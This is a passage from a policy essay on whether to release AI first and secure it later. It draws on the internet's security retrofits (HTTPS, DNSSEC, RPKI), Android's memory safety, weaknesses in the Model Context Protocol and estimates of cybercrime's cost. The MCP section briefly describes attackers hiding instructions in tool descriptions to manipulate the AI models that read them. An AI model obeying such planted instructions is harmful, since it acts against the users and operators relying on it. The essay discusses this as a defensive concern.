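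All twelve launch partners were American. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications were poorly represented at first, and it added organisations from these fields in June. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it chose, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The choice was sensible because a company that fixes widely used software can protect all its customers at once.

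But a customer still has to install the fix, and a small hospital may have nobody to do it. Early access for the hospital's suppliers also doesn't fix flaws in software that the hospital wrote or altered itself. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, but the first two rounds offered them to about 200 organisations. News of the Morris worm's patches also reached well-connected experts first, but now one company decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

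### Protecting what attackers target

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that efforts to control who gets powerful models receive too much attention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. They expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly because organisations take time to change how they work.

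But an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. For that protection, they rely on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as a form of nonproliferation, the policy of preventing dangerous technology from spreading. Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best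 closed ones. To delay AI's spread by more than a few months, they argue, a government would have to control which models and research people may publish, and would need new powers as the technology advanced.

Resilience doesn't depend on keeping a particular model out of an attacker's hands. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* reaches a similar conclusion, because a sophisticated attacker can avoid a hosted model's restrictions by using an open one. Policy therefore has to deal with what happens once attackers have a model.

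Kapoor and Narayanan use cybersecurity as their model for resilience. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was to strengthen the targets rather than restrict computers. Companies paid people who reported flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their software automatically and distributed patches more efficiently.

One of the tools they used was the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to another program to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why AI that finds flaws should need extraordinary restrictions when fuzzers did not.

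A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but turning the crash into an attack usually takes a skilled person. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview developed many such attacks without human help, and that it found a flaw in FFmpeg code that automated tests had run millions of times. If most people lacked the skill to exploit what fuzzers found, then the fact that fuzzers did little harm is weak evidence that a tool supplying that skill would also do little harm.

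These defences also did not reach shared flaws such as those in the Border Gateway Protocol, which no organisation can repair alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful. They recall that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and they accept that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage. They call Glasswing "important but insufficient", because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies remain poorly defended. They would extend AI-assisted security testing, and payments for reporting flaws, to these places. They also think that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time. Early access and resilience are therefore both needed, since defenders can do little with a head start if they lack the staff and money to use it.

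All this requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is poor at such work. Someone who favours safeguards first could reply that regulating a few AI companies is more realistic than improving thousands of hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a system with a single barrier has no protection left when that barrier fails, and that one discovery that made powerful models cheaper to train could make it fail.

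The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Even so, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described resilience that November as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. It calls for several kinds of defence, with resilience at the centre and work on making the models themselves safe as only one part. Bommasani also helped write the California Report, which urged early action. That is compatible with putting resilience at the centre, because hospitals and water systems take years to improve, so the work has to start early.

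### Harms that allow no recovery

Cybersecurity became more resilient partly because companies could recover from an attack, restoring their files and preparing for the next one. But a pandemic started on purpose might kill millions of people before anyone had learned how to respond. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that developers are now applying to biology the methods they refined on software, and that models with abilities found only in today's best ones will eventually run on ordinary computers. On this view, some harms leave people so little able to defend themselves afterwards that the only safe place to stop them is in the model itself.

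Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker who gets help from a model can still be stopped before doing harm. Besides information, making a biological weapon requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from instructions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. Trusted experts can try to get past these controls to find the gaps. These measures would also help against an attacker who had never used AI.

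Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, takes the danger of mass casualties seriously and agrees with much of the argument for restricting access. But she concludes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a strict regime would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom. She considers resilience a better approach, though imperfect.

The reply is convincing as long as an attacker has to get something from a supplier who can refuse. It is weaker if even one supplier doesn't screen its orders, or if an attacker can make what he needs. Screening also has to be working before a model that can help with such a weapon becomes widely available. If it isn't, someone who prefers resilience to nonproliferation still has a reason to delay that model's release.

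## How well security was added to the internet afterwards

The case for releasing a technology first and repairing it later depends on the repairs working. Some of the internet's security repairs have worked well, but others have barely begun, even though engineers had usable designs for all of them years ago.

HTTPS encrypts HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, to stop anyone between a reader and a website from reading or altering what they send each other. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into internet addresses, so that computers can detect a forged answer. RPKI lets a network check whether another network is entitled to announce a route to a set of addresses, which the Border Gateway Protocol does not do by itself.

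The HTTPS figures below count page visits in Google's Chrome browser and come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The other figures come from *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) and *Routing security in APAC* (2026), both by APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

| | Standard | Adoption | What moved adoption |
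|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | About 97 to over 99 percent of visits to public sites, depending on the operating system (2025) | Free certificates, browser warnings, government and payment-card rules |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | 7 percent of domains signed; 36 percent of lookups pass through a server that checks signatures (2025) | Better tools, and automation by some national registries |
| RPKI | 2012 | 60.3 percent of routes valid; 26.6 percent of measurement points reject false routes (February 2026) | Address registries and a few very large networks |

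### Encrypting the web

For years after 2000, websites used HTTPS mainly for payments, because the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017, and that most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed statement from a certification authority that a particular key belongs to that site. Certificates cost money, and installing one was difficult even for experts.

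Then three things changed within a few years. A new certification authority, Let's Encrypt, gave away certificates and automated their installation. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Browser makers began warning people about unencrypted pages. The encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. The changes came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed. Chrome began labeling HTTP sites "Not Secure" in 2018, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), and by then the share had been climbing for about three years.

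After 2020, progress mostly stopped. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to devices such as home routers. Millions of networks use the same private addresses for these devices, so no authority can confirm who owns an address and issue a certificate for it. But Thompson and colleagues also found organisations that could have switched to encryption fairly easily but had never given it attention. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page. Visitors would hardly notice this, but an attacker can use a single unencrypted connection to send them to a malicious site.

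Chrome increased the pressure to use HTTPS in stages. In 2021 it began trying HTTPS first for addresses that people typed, in 2022 it offered an optional warning, and in October 2026 it started asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome waited because any warning stronger than a label would have ruined browsing while a lot of the web was unencrypted. The label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. By 2025 HTTPS was so widespread that a trial of the stricter warning interrupted the typical user less than once a week, which made enforcement tolerable.

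Encryption also becomes outdated, and companies are now replacing methods that HTTPS has long relied on because large quantum computers could break them. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificates that depend on one type of certification authority key. Anyone visiting a site that still has such a certificate will see a full-page warning. On the same day Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, moved its deadline for completing the change from 2029 to 2027 because AI had accelerated the relevant research. Replacing a certificate is a much smaller job than adopting encryption for the first time, but website owners have little more than three months to do it, which gives some idea of how much power browser makers now have over the web's security.

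### Signing the internet's directory

A mistake with DNSSEC can make a site unreachable, a risk that HTTPS mostly doesn't carry. The owner of a domain signs its records with a key and asks the registry above it, such as the one that runs .com, to publish a matching fingerprint of the key. If the key and fingerprint don't match, every server that checks signatures rejects the domain's records, and people who rely on those servers can't reach the site. Owners also have to replace their keys from time to time, and each replacement is another chance to make that mistake. An owner who never turns DNSSEC on avoids this risk, and browsers don't warn visitors that it's missing.

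In CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026), Ramil Mastiyev of Huawei argues that this ongoing maintenance keeps adoption low. He checked 905 domains in twelve sectors and found DNSSEC on about 34 percent of government domains outside the United States, 20 percent of the largest cloud companies' domains and 3 percent of sports brands' domains. The cloud companies employ some of the best engineers in the field, so a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. Mastiyev suspects that adoption depends on whether an organisation has made signing somebody's routine job. He chose the domains himself and some sectors are small, so the exact ranking of sectors is less reliable than the finding that adoption varies widely between them.

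Checking signatures doesn't help much while so few domains have them. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of lookups through Cloudflare's public lookup service in September 2026 were for signed domains. Only 0.54 percent of lookups had validation all the way to the end user.

Automation could remove most of the work, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. A domain's operator publishes the details of a new key and signs them with the old one, and the registry then updates the fingerprint without anyone filling in a form. Several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Czechia and Sweden, already do this. The registry for .com, which has 42 percent of the world's domains (159.4 million), can't do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

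ICANN's security committee, SSAC (2026), recommended in August that automation become standard practice, and engineers have published the operating guidelines it had asked for. Central control can delay a repair as well as speed it up. ICANN has some reason to be careful, since a mistake in .com would affect far more people than one in a small country's registry.

### Checking routes without replacing the protocol

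RPKI works without changes to the Border Gateway Protocol, which would have been nearly impossible to make. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce them, and other networks can then reject any announcement that contradicts it. A network that does neither carries on as before, so networks don't all have to adopt RPKI at once.

Adoption was slow at first and then sped up. According to LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, the share of valid routes rose from 14 percent in 2019 to 51 percent in 2025. China had long been the largest holdout, but Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the country's national registry raised coverage there from 4 percent to 81 percent between April and July 2026 by publishing statements for the big internet providers. Worldwide coverage was a record 67 percent by 29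 June, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), although trackers use slightly different counting methods.

A published statement protects nobody until other networks act on it, and most don't. APNIC explains that publishing is easy and fairly safe, whereas a network that starts rejecting routes may block legitimate traffic because of an error in someone's statement. For example, North Korea, which has only four routes to the rest of the internet, had a national outage because of a mistake in its statement for them.

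The internet is better protected against false routes than the low share of networks rejecting them suggests, because networks differ enormously in size. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* credits most of this protection to the backbone providers, the giant networks that carry traffic between the others. Enough of them now reject false routes that such a route rarely spreads beyond a third of the internet, according to Kentik's measurements.

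RPKI is still only a partial fix. It checks which network a route starts from but not the path it takes, so an attacker can name the legitimate network as the starting point and falsely claim to be on the path to it.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Bucknall and colleagues attribute part of the delay in these repairs to a collective-action problem. Everyone would benefit if everyone adopted the protection, but the first to adopt it gain little.

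Suppose there are ten networks, and switching to a secure protocol costs each of them 3 units. A connection is secure only if the networks at both ends have switched, and each secure connection is worth 1 unit to each of those two networks. The first network to switch gains nothing, so it is 3 units worse off. The second gains 1, so it is 2 worse off. A network breaks even if three others have already switched, and benefits overall if four have. If all ten switched, each would gain 9 and be 6 better off. But as long as nobody has switched, each network does best by not switching, so all ten can remain insecure indefinitely.

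In the same example, three changes could get networks to switch. If free tools cut the cost of switching from 3 units to half a unit, the second network to switch comes out ahead, and only the first needs persuading. If a government orders four networks to switch together, those four break even, the fifth gains 1 unit, and the others have good reason to follow. If a powerful company makes networks lose 4 units by staying insecure, even the first network does better by switching.

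DNSSEC and RPKI fit this pattern well, because some people have to sign and others have to check, and neither group gains much until the other acts. HTTPS fits it less well. Browsers could already handle encryption, so a website that adopted it protected its visitors at once, whatever other websites did. Website owners held back mainly because of the expense and trouble, and because leaving a page unencrypted did them very little harm. This probably helps explain why HTTPS has spread so much further than DNSSEC.

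### Repairs within one company

A company that controls a whole product has fewer people to persuade. In January 2002, after worms had spread widely through Microsoft's software, Bill Gates sent employees a memo called "Trustworthy Computing" that told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft paused work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers took security training and searched the code for flaws. In 2004 it made security reviews a regular part of development and released a free update that turned on Windows XP's firewall by default.

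The search missed important flaws, including one that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003. That flaw was also present in Windows Server 2003, the first major version of Windows to come out of the new effort. Microsoft had changed its way of working, but its engineers were still looking for individual mistakes in an enormous amount of old code.

Google later tried to prevent the memory errors that Williams-King and colleagues use as a precedent by writing much of Android's new code in languages that don't permit them, mainly Rust. ThreatDown reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The number then fell below 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). These flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities when the change began and 24 percent six years later. Google (2025) put them below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

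The number of memory flaws also fell by more than three quarters, so their share didn't fall simply because other kinds of flaw had become more common. Google also found about a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line in its Rust code than in its C and C++ code. The programs differ in age and purpose, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

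Google got this result without rewriting all of Android. The safer language didn't slow its engineers down, although people on both sides of the argument over AI tend to assume that protection delays a product. The engineers had to reverse changes written in Rust about a quarter as often, and reviewing those changes took 25 percent less time.

### The protocol that connects AI agents to tools

Bucknall and colleagues published their history of these repairs in October 2026 as a warning about the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a shared set of rules for connecting AI agents to outside tools, so that developers don't need a different method for each tool. Anthropic released it in November 2024. About 15 months later, a survey counted more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

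One of MCP's weaknesses has already proved hard to remove. In March 2025 the protocol gained optional authorisation, which lets servers control who may use them. It relied on a method that lets an unfamiliar program register itself when it first connects. Server developers often lacked the expertise to set this up correctly. When researchers tested servers that used authorisation, 96.6 percent had a flaw in this registration method, such as one that let attackers intercept the codes granting access. MCP's maintainers adopted a different method that November, but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

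In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed another weakness. An agent's software starts an MCP server on the same computer by passing a command from its settings to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can alter the settings may be able to run their own program. The official development kits work this way, so every server built with them has the same problem. One proposed fix, launching only verified servers, would have broken the way every existing server of this type starts.

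Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes the settings are trustworthy and leaves safeguards to application developers. The ARPANET's designers had similarly left each site to protect its own computers.

These examples do not show that MCP has built up a security deficit like the internet's. Bucknall and colleagues say they do not establish one, and argue only that the conditions for it are present. The 96.6 percent figure covers only tested servers that had authorisation and concerns a flaw in one method of registration, so it is not the share of all MCP servers that an attacker could break into.

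Some security problems also lie outside the protocol. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description to manipulate the AI model that reads it, much as a phishing email tricks a person. Many such attacks don't yet have a robust fix that could go into a standard. The models also change every few months, which may remove old weaknesses or introduce new ones.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying what worked for HTTPS to secure MCP. Free tools could scan and certify servers, the official kits could warn users about unverified ones, and governments or large companies could refuse to rely on critical servers without certification. MCP also has more central control than the internet has had since it opened to commerce. Two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments have the final say over MCP, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, dominate the foundation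 that oversees it. Bucknall and colleagues worry that the wider community can't hold them to account, but accept that this concentrated power might help get security measures adopted.

They nevertheless advise assuming that agent protocols could face at least as much difficulty as the internet did. This seems too strong. If the companies behind the most popular agents agreed to refuse connections to insecure servers, they could put the same kind of pressure on server authors that Chrome puts on websites. It is much less certain that the companies would accept the disruption, as the reply to OX Security suggests.

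### When a retrofit succeeds

The spread of HTTPS and the fall in Android's memory flaws are the clearest successes. In both cases engineers had a working remedy, and a few organisations could spread it without everyone's agreement. People who adopted it benefited straight away, and the old system kept running during the change. RPKI is catching up because registries and backbone providers can act on behalf of many others. DNSSEC has been technically ready since 2005, but the owner of a typical domain still gets little in return for the work and risk of adopting it.

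Developers of hosted AI models can change them for every user at once, so they don't face the collective-action problem that delayed DNSSEC. But some faults, such as the gaps in safety training, have no dependable fix yet. The internet's history is mostly about known fixes that people were slow to adopt, so it offers only limited guidance on such faults.

Android's example is more encouraging, because Google improved its security so much by changing how it wrote new code. An AI developer can similarly filter the training data for its next model, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and leave the old model to be replaced. But memory errors stayed much the same for decades, which gave programmers time to design languages that prevent them. A new AI model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, and the developer has to predict them before deciding what to filter out.

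Open-weight models are harder to secure after release. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Building Trust* that publicly available models seemed to lack arrangements that users of maintained software take for granted, such as a clear owner and a process for tracking and fixing problems. Developers can create those arrangements, but somebody who runs an altered copy on their own computer doesn't have to go through anything like Chrome. The sites that distribute models could warn people before they download an unsafe version, but that wouldn't affect copies people already have.

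## What internet insecurity has cost

People who agree that the internet's repairs came late can still disagree about how much that mattered. The case for releasing the internet first is strong if insecurity has been a minor expense, but much weaker if it has cost several percent of the economy every year. Published estimates differ too much to settle this. One study's figures for the United States in 2016 range from $41.5 billion to $770 billion.

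### Losses, defences and lost business

In 2011 Detica, part of the British defence company BAE, estimated for the UK Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, about 1.8 percent of its economy. It estimated that companies bore £21 billion of this, mostly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Many experts disbelieved the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence then asked a group of academics what was known about the cost of cybercrime.

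*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) divides the cost to society into three parts. Direct losses are what victims lose, such as money taken from an account and the time spent sorting out the mess. Defence costs include antivirus software, spam filters, patching and police work. Indirect losses fall on society more generally, and include the online business people avoid for fear of fraud.

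For the newest kinds of crime, direct losses were by far the smallest part of the cost. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its operators about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. Companies' general defences cost roughly $10 billion a year, antivirus software $3.4 billion, and cleaning up infected computers another $10 billion. Even a free patch can be expensive to install. Each time Google updated the core of the operating system on its employees' workstations, restarting the machines cost it more than $1 million in lost work.

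Fear of fraud also seems to have cost more than fraud itself. Online card fraud came to about $4.2 billion worldwide in 2010. Anderson's group put the cost of consumers' lost confidence at about $10 billion, and that of merchants turning away orders they found suspicious at about $20 billion. Both estimates are very uncertain. People afraid to buy a kettle online usually buy one in a shop, so society loses only the convenience and savings of the online sale, and the group had to guess what those were worth.

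The group refused to add its figures into a total because the largest were among the roughest estimates, and people would have quoted the sum without the warnings.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by several of the same researchers, found much the same pattern. Tax and welfare fraud, which now happens largely on computers, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and the new computer crimes only tens of cents. Defending against the tools behind payment fraud and computer crime cost tens of dollars more, so counting only what criminals steal misses much of the cost of insecurity.

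### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Researchers often estimate losses by asking a sample of people what they lost and scaling up the answers. This works well for things spread fairly evenly, such as voting intentions. It works less well for losses to crime, because most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal.

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) show in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* how one survey answer can distort an estimate of national losses. If 1,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who reports losing $50,000 adds $50,000 × 200,000, or $10 billion, to the estimated national total, whether that person really lost the money, misremembered or made it up.

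Mistakes like this tend to push the total up, because nobody can report losing less than nothing, but there is no limit to how much a person can exaggerate. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and discarded two answers. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate. The commission's published figures were $47 billion for 2004, $15.6 billion for 2006 and $54 billion for 2008. Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims* joked about the drop in 2006.

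The problem is worse when a crime is rare. If it affects 2 percent of people, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 victims. If losses are distributed as unequally as wealth is in America, one of those victims will account for about half of the total loss. Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely to respond, the survey will make the crime look about five times as common as it is.

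But some surveys miss real costs. In one of the UK government's *Analysis of the full cost of cyber security breaches case studies*, an organisation first said that a breach had cost it nothing, then arrived at £8,130 after using a tool that prompted it to count costs such as staff time spent investigating and dealing with complaints. Florêncio and Herley's criticism is a good reason to distrust the totals, but it doesn't prove that the real losses were small.

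### Complaints and individual attacks

Counting reported crimes avoids scaling up from a sample. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Those losses equal about 0.1 percent of American GDP in 2018, and a smaller share of GDP today.

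Many victims never file a complaint, and those who do may leave out much of the damage. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, accounted for more than 3,600 complaints but only $32.3 million in reported losses. Security Point Break (2026) reports the FBI's explanation that many victims don't include the cost of repairs or of business lost while their systems were down.

In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and disrupted large companies. Richard Clayton, who worked on both academic studies of cybercrime's cost, put the worms' combined damage at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion in *Plus Ça Change* (2019). Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, estimated that NotPetya alone did more than $10 billion in damage.

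Even a victim may not know what an attack cost. The chipmaker TSMC first estimated its losses at $255 million and later lowered the estimate to $84 million. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million from its insurer after NotPetya, and the insurer refused to pay, arguing in part that the attack was an act of war.

### Estimates for the whole economy

In 2018 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or 0.31 to 0.58 percent of GDP (Insurance Journal, 2018).

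SecureWorld (2018) reported that the estimate relied mostly on how companies' share prices reacted to breaches and other incidents. This method can pick up losses that a company would rather not disclose, if investors guess them correctly. But a share price reflects what the company's owners expect to lose, which can be much less than the harm to customers whose data it held. The customers' loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people who didn't make the decision that caused it. The Council of Economic Advisers warns in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities can lead companies to spend too little on security.

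The California Report (Bommasani et al.), which argues that the United States missed its chance to secure the internet, gives a much higher figure. It says that the missed chance now costs the country "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence that consumers lose an estimated 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP a year. These statements are very hard to reconcile, since that range was equivalent to $168 billion to $770 billion in 2016.

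The California Report cites a web page for the range from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The page summarises *Cybercrime Losses*, a study by the agency's economist Douglas Thomas (2020). But Thomas estimated losses for businesses, not consumers, and only for 2016, using data from a 2005 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey.

The bureau had approached 35,596 businesses, and 8,079 replied. Of those, 3,247 had lost money, a total of $867 million, or an average of $107,266 per respondent. For a high estimate, Thomas assumed that all 5.6 million American firms lost as much as the respondents in comparable industries, and adjusted for inflation. For a low estimate, he assumed that the businesses that hadn't replied had lost nothing, which reduced the average to $24,345. He then ran a simulation that varied these and other assumptions, and published its lowest and highest results as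 the range.

Actual losses could be lower than the bottom of Thomas's range. He treats that figure as a minimum because some of the businesses that didn't reply must have lost something. But his calculation adjusts for a firm's industry and not its size, so a family restaurant counts for as much as a national chain. If large companies made up a greater share of the survey than of the economy, both ends of the range could be much too high.

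The survey's median loss was $6,000. If every firm lost that much, the total would be $41.5 billion, about 0.2 percent of GDP. This is probably too low, because a median doesn't reflect the size of the largest losses, but it shows how much of the range depends on a small number of businesses. Thomas thinks his estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because the digital economy more than doubled between 2005 and 2016.

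His definition of cybercrime also includes embezzlement and fraud committed with a computer. An accountant can steal through the company's own payment system without exploiting a flaw in TCP/IP. So the range would not measure the cost of the internet's early design even if it were accurate. Bommasani and colleagues can still argue that early choices persist, but they would need other evidence to show how much the internet's early choices cost.

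| Source | Period and place | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 2010, world | Online card fraud | $4.2 billion |
| Anderson and colleagues | 2010, world | Companies' general defences | About $10 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 2016, US | Malicious cyber activity, mostly judged from share prices | $57–109 billion |
| Thomas | 2016, US | Business losses, scaled up from a 2005 survey | $168–770 billion |
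| Clayton | 2017 attacks, world | WannaCry and NotPetya together | Perhaps $1–2 billion |
| FBI, reported by Help Net Security | 2025, US | Losses in complaints to the FBI | $20.9 billion |

### The trillion-dollar figures

Companies that sell security have sometimes given much larger totals. In 2009 Edward Amoroso, AT&T's chief security officer, told a Senate committee that cybercriminals' revenues were about $1 trillion. A researcher at Cisco put that year's losses at $560 million, nearly 1,800 times less.

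Amoroso's figure is very hard to believe. Anderson and colleagues estimated that criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen per year from the new kinds of online fraud. Even at $2 from each of the world's seven billion people, they would have earned only $14 billion.

Some of the gap comes from what the companies choose to include. *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, a report by Malekos Smith and Lostri for the antivirus company McAfee, lists lost opportunities, downtime, reduced efficiency, brand damage and harm to employees' morale. These can be real costs, but most have no market price, and they overlap. If a company's computers are down for a day, the same lost work could be counted twice, as downtime and as reduced efficiency.

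A vendor that benefits commercially from a large estimate may still be right. The bigger problem is that outsiders often can't check the estimate because, as Thomas found, publishers tend to explain only part of their methods. McAfee itself said in 2018 that estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to a trillion or more, and attributed the range to missing data and different methods. Some reports avoid giving a total, including the Home Office's *Understanding costs of cyber crime*, which concentrates on improving the data.

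### The internet's benefits

The American digital economy produced about $1.4 trillion in 2017, or 6.9 percent of GDP, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures that Thomas cites. It had grown by 9.9 percent a year since 1997, while the whole economy grew by 2.3 percent. The losses that the Council of Economic Advisers estimated equal about 4 to 8 percent of the digital economy's 2017 output. Thomas's highest estimate equals more than half of that output. This is another reason to doubt the estimate, although many of the victims are outside the digital economy.

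The size of the digital economy is a poor measure of the internet's benefits, though, because it includes sales that would otherwise have taken place in shops and leaves out most of the value people get from free services such as email and search. The first error overstates the benefits and the second understates them, both by unknown amounts.

Payment fraud is a better comparison, because its costs and benefits come from the same activity. Between the 2012 and 2019 studies, fraud losses more than doubled because people were buying more, but they fell slightly as a share of all payments. This fits the view that insecurity is a tolerable expense of a very useful system, and Anderson and colleagues accept that society could gain overall even if the cost of crime rose.

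These figures fit David Clark's verdict that the internet's benefits have outweighed its harms, but they don't compare the internet with a safer one.

### What earlier security would have saved

The comparison with an internet secured earlier comes down to three amounts:

*Net cost of releasing first = costs that earlier security would have avoided − the cost of that security − the benefits lost through delay or lower use*

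None of the estimates above measures how much of the cost earlier security would have avoided, which may be much less than the total. About 85 percent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came from fraud, above all fake investments. Encryption doesn't stop a swindler from talking someone into a fake investment. A reliable way to check who had sent an email would have stopped some frauds, such as those in which a criminal impersonates a company's chief executive and asks for a payment, but it wouldn't have helped people who knowingly sent money to a stranger.

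Some online crime would have happened offline without the internet. For example, welfare fraud in Britain was about 0.8 percent of spending when most claims were made online, almost the same as a few years earlier, when people claimed in person.

Criminals also adapt to new safeguards. After British banks introduced cards with security chips, thieves used doctored card readers to steal card details and PINs. They made copies with older magnetic stripes, and when British cash machines began rejecting these, the thieves withdrew the money abroad. So a safeguard can work well and still prevent much less than the total losses from the crime it targets.

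A made-up example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose insecurity costs 0.5 percent of GDP every year, and earlier safeguards would have prevented a fifth of that. Over 30 years, they would have saved 3 percent of one year's GDP. If the internet is worth 5 percent of GDP a year and the safeguards had no cost other than the delay, they would have been worth a delay of up to about seven months. If they would have prevented half of the same losses, they would have been worth a delay of up to a year and a half.

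The example ignores economic growth and treats security as one package to accept or reject, though each safeguard had its own cost. Bellovin's unpredictable starting numbers needed to prevent only a little harm to be worthwhile, while keys for every user would have had to prevent a great deal. There is fairly good evidence that people should have adopted the cheap safeguards sooner, but much too little to say whether they should have held back the network for the expensive ones.

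More policing might also have prevented some of the losses blamed on the internet's insecurity. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent about $400 million a year on enforcement against cybercrime, less than an eighth of what people spent on antivirus software. They recommended spending less on defences such as antivirus and firewalls, and far more on catching criminals.

### Average losses and rare disasters

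Estimates of the losses from AI are only starting to appear. The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI-related scams, which drew 22,364 complaints and caused losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is about 4 percent of all losses reported to the FBI.

This figure doesn't measure the cost of releasing AI early, any more than the larger totals do for the internet. Some of the criminals would have run the same scams without AI, and some victims won't have realised that AI was involved. Supporters of safeguards would need to estimate how much of the loss a particular safeguard would have prevented, and supporters of quick release would need to estimate what people would have missed while they waited for it. Both estimates are easier to make for one safeguard on one model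 than for AI as a whole.

The internet's record gives some support to releasing first when the harms are frequent and limited, as with scams. Payment fraud grew along with the payment system and did not overwhelm it. But the record is a poor guide to rare disasters, because an average over years without one leaves out the harm they cause.

A technology with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $100 billion a year, about the same as the Council of Economic Advisers' upper estimate for all malicious cyber activity. Yet the chance that 30 years would pass without the disaster is about 74 percent, and anyone who added up the losses from those years would put the technology's cost at zero. If people couldn't recover from the disaster, even the $100 billion would understate how much the risk matters.

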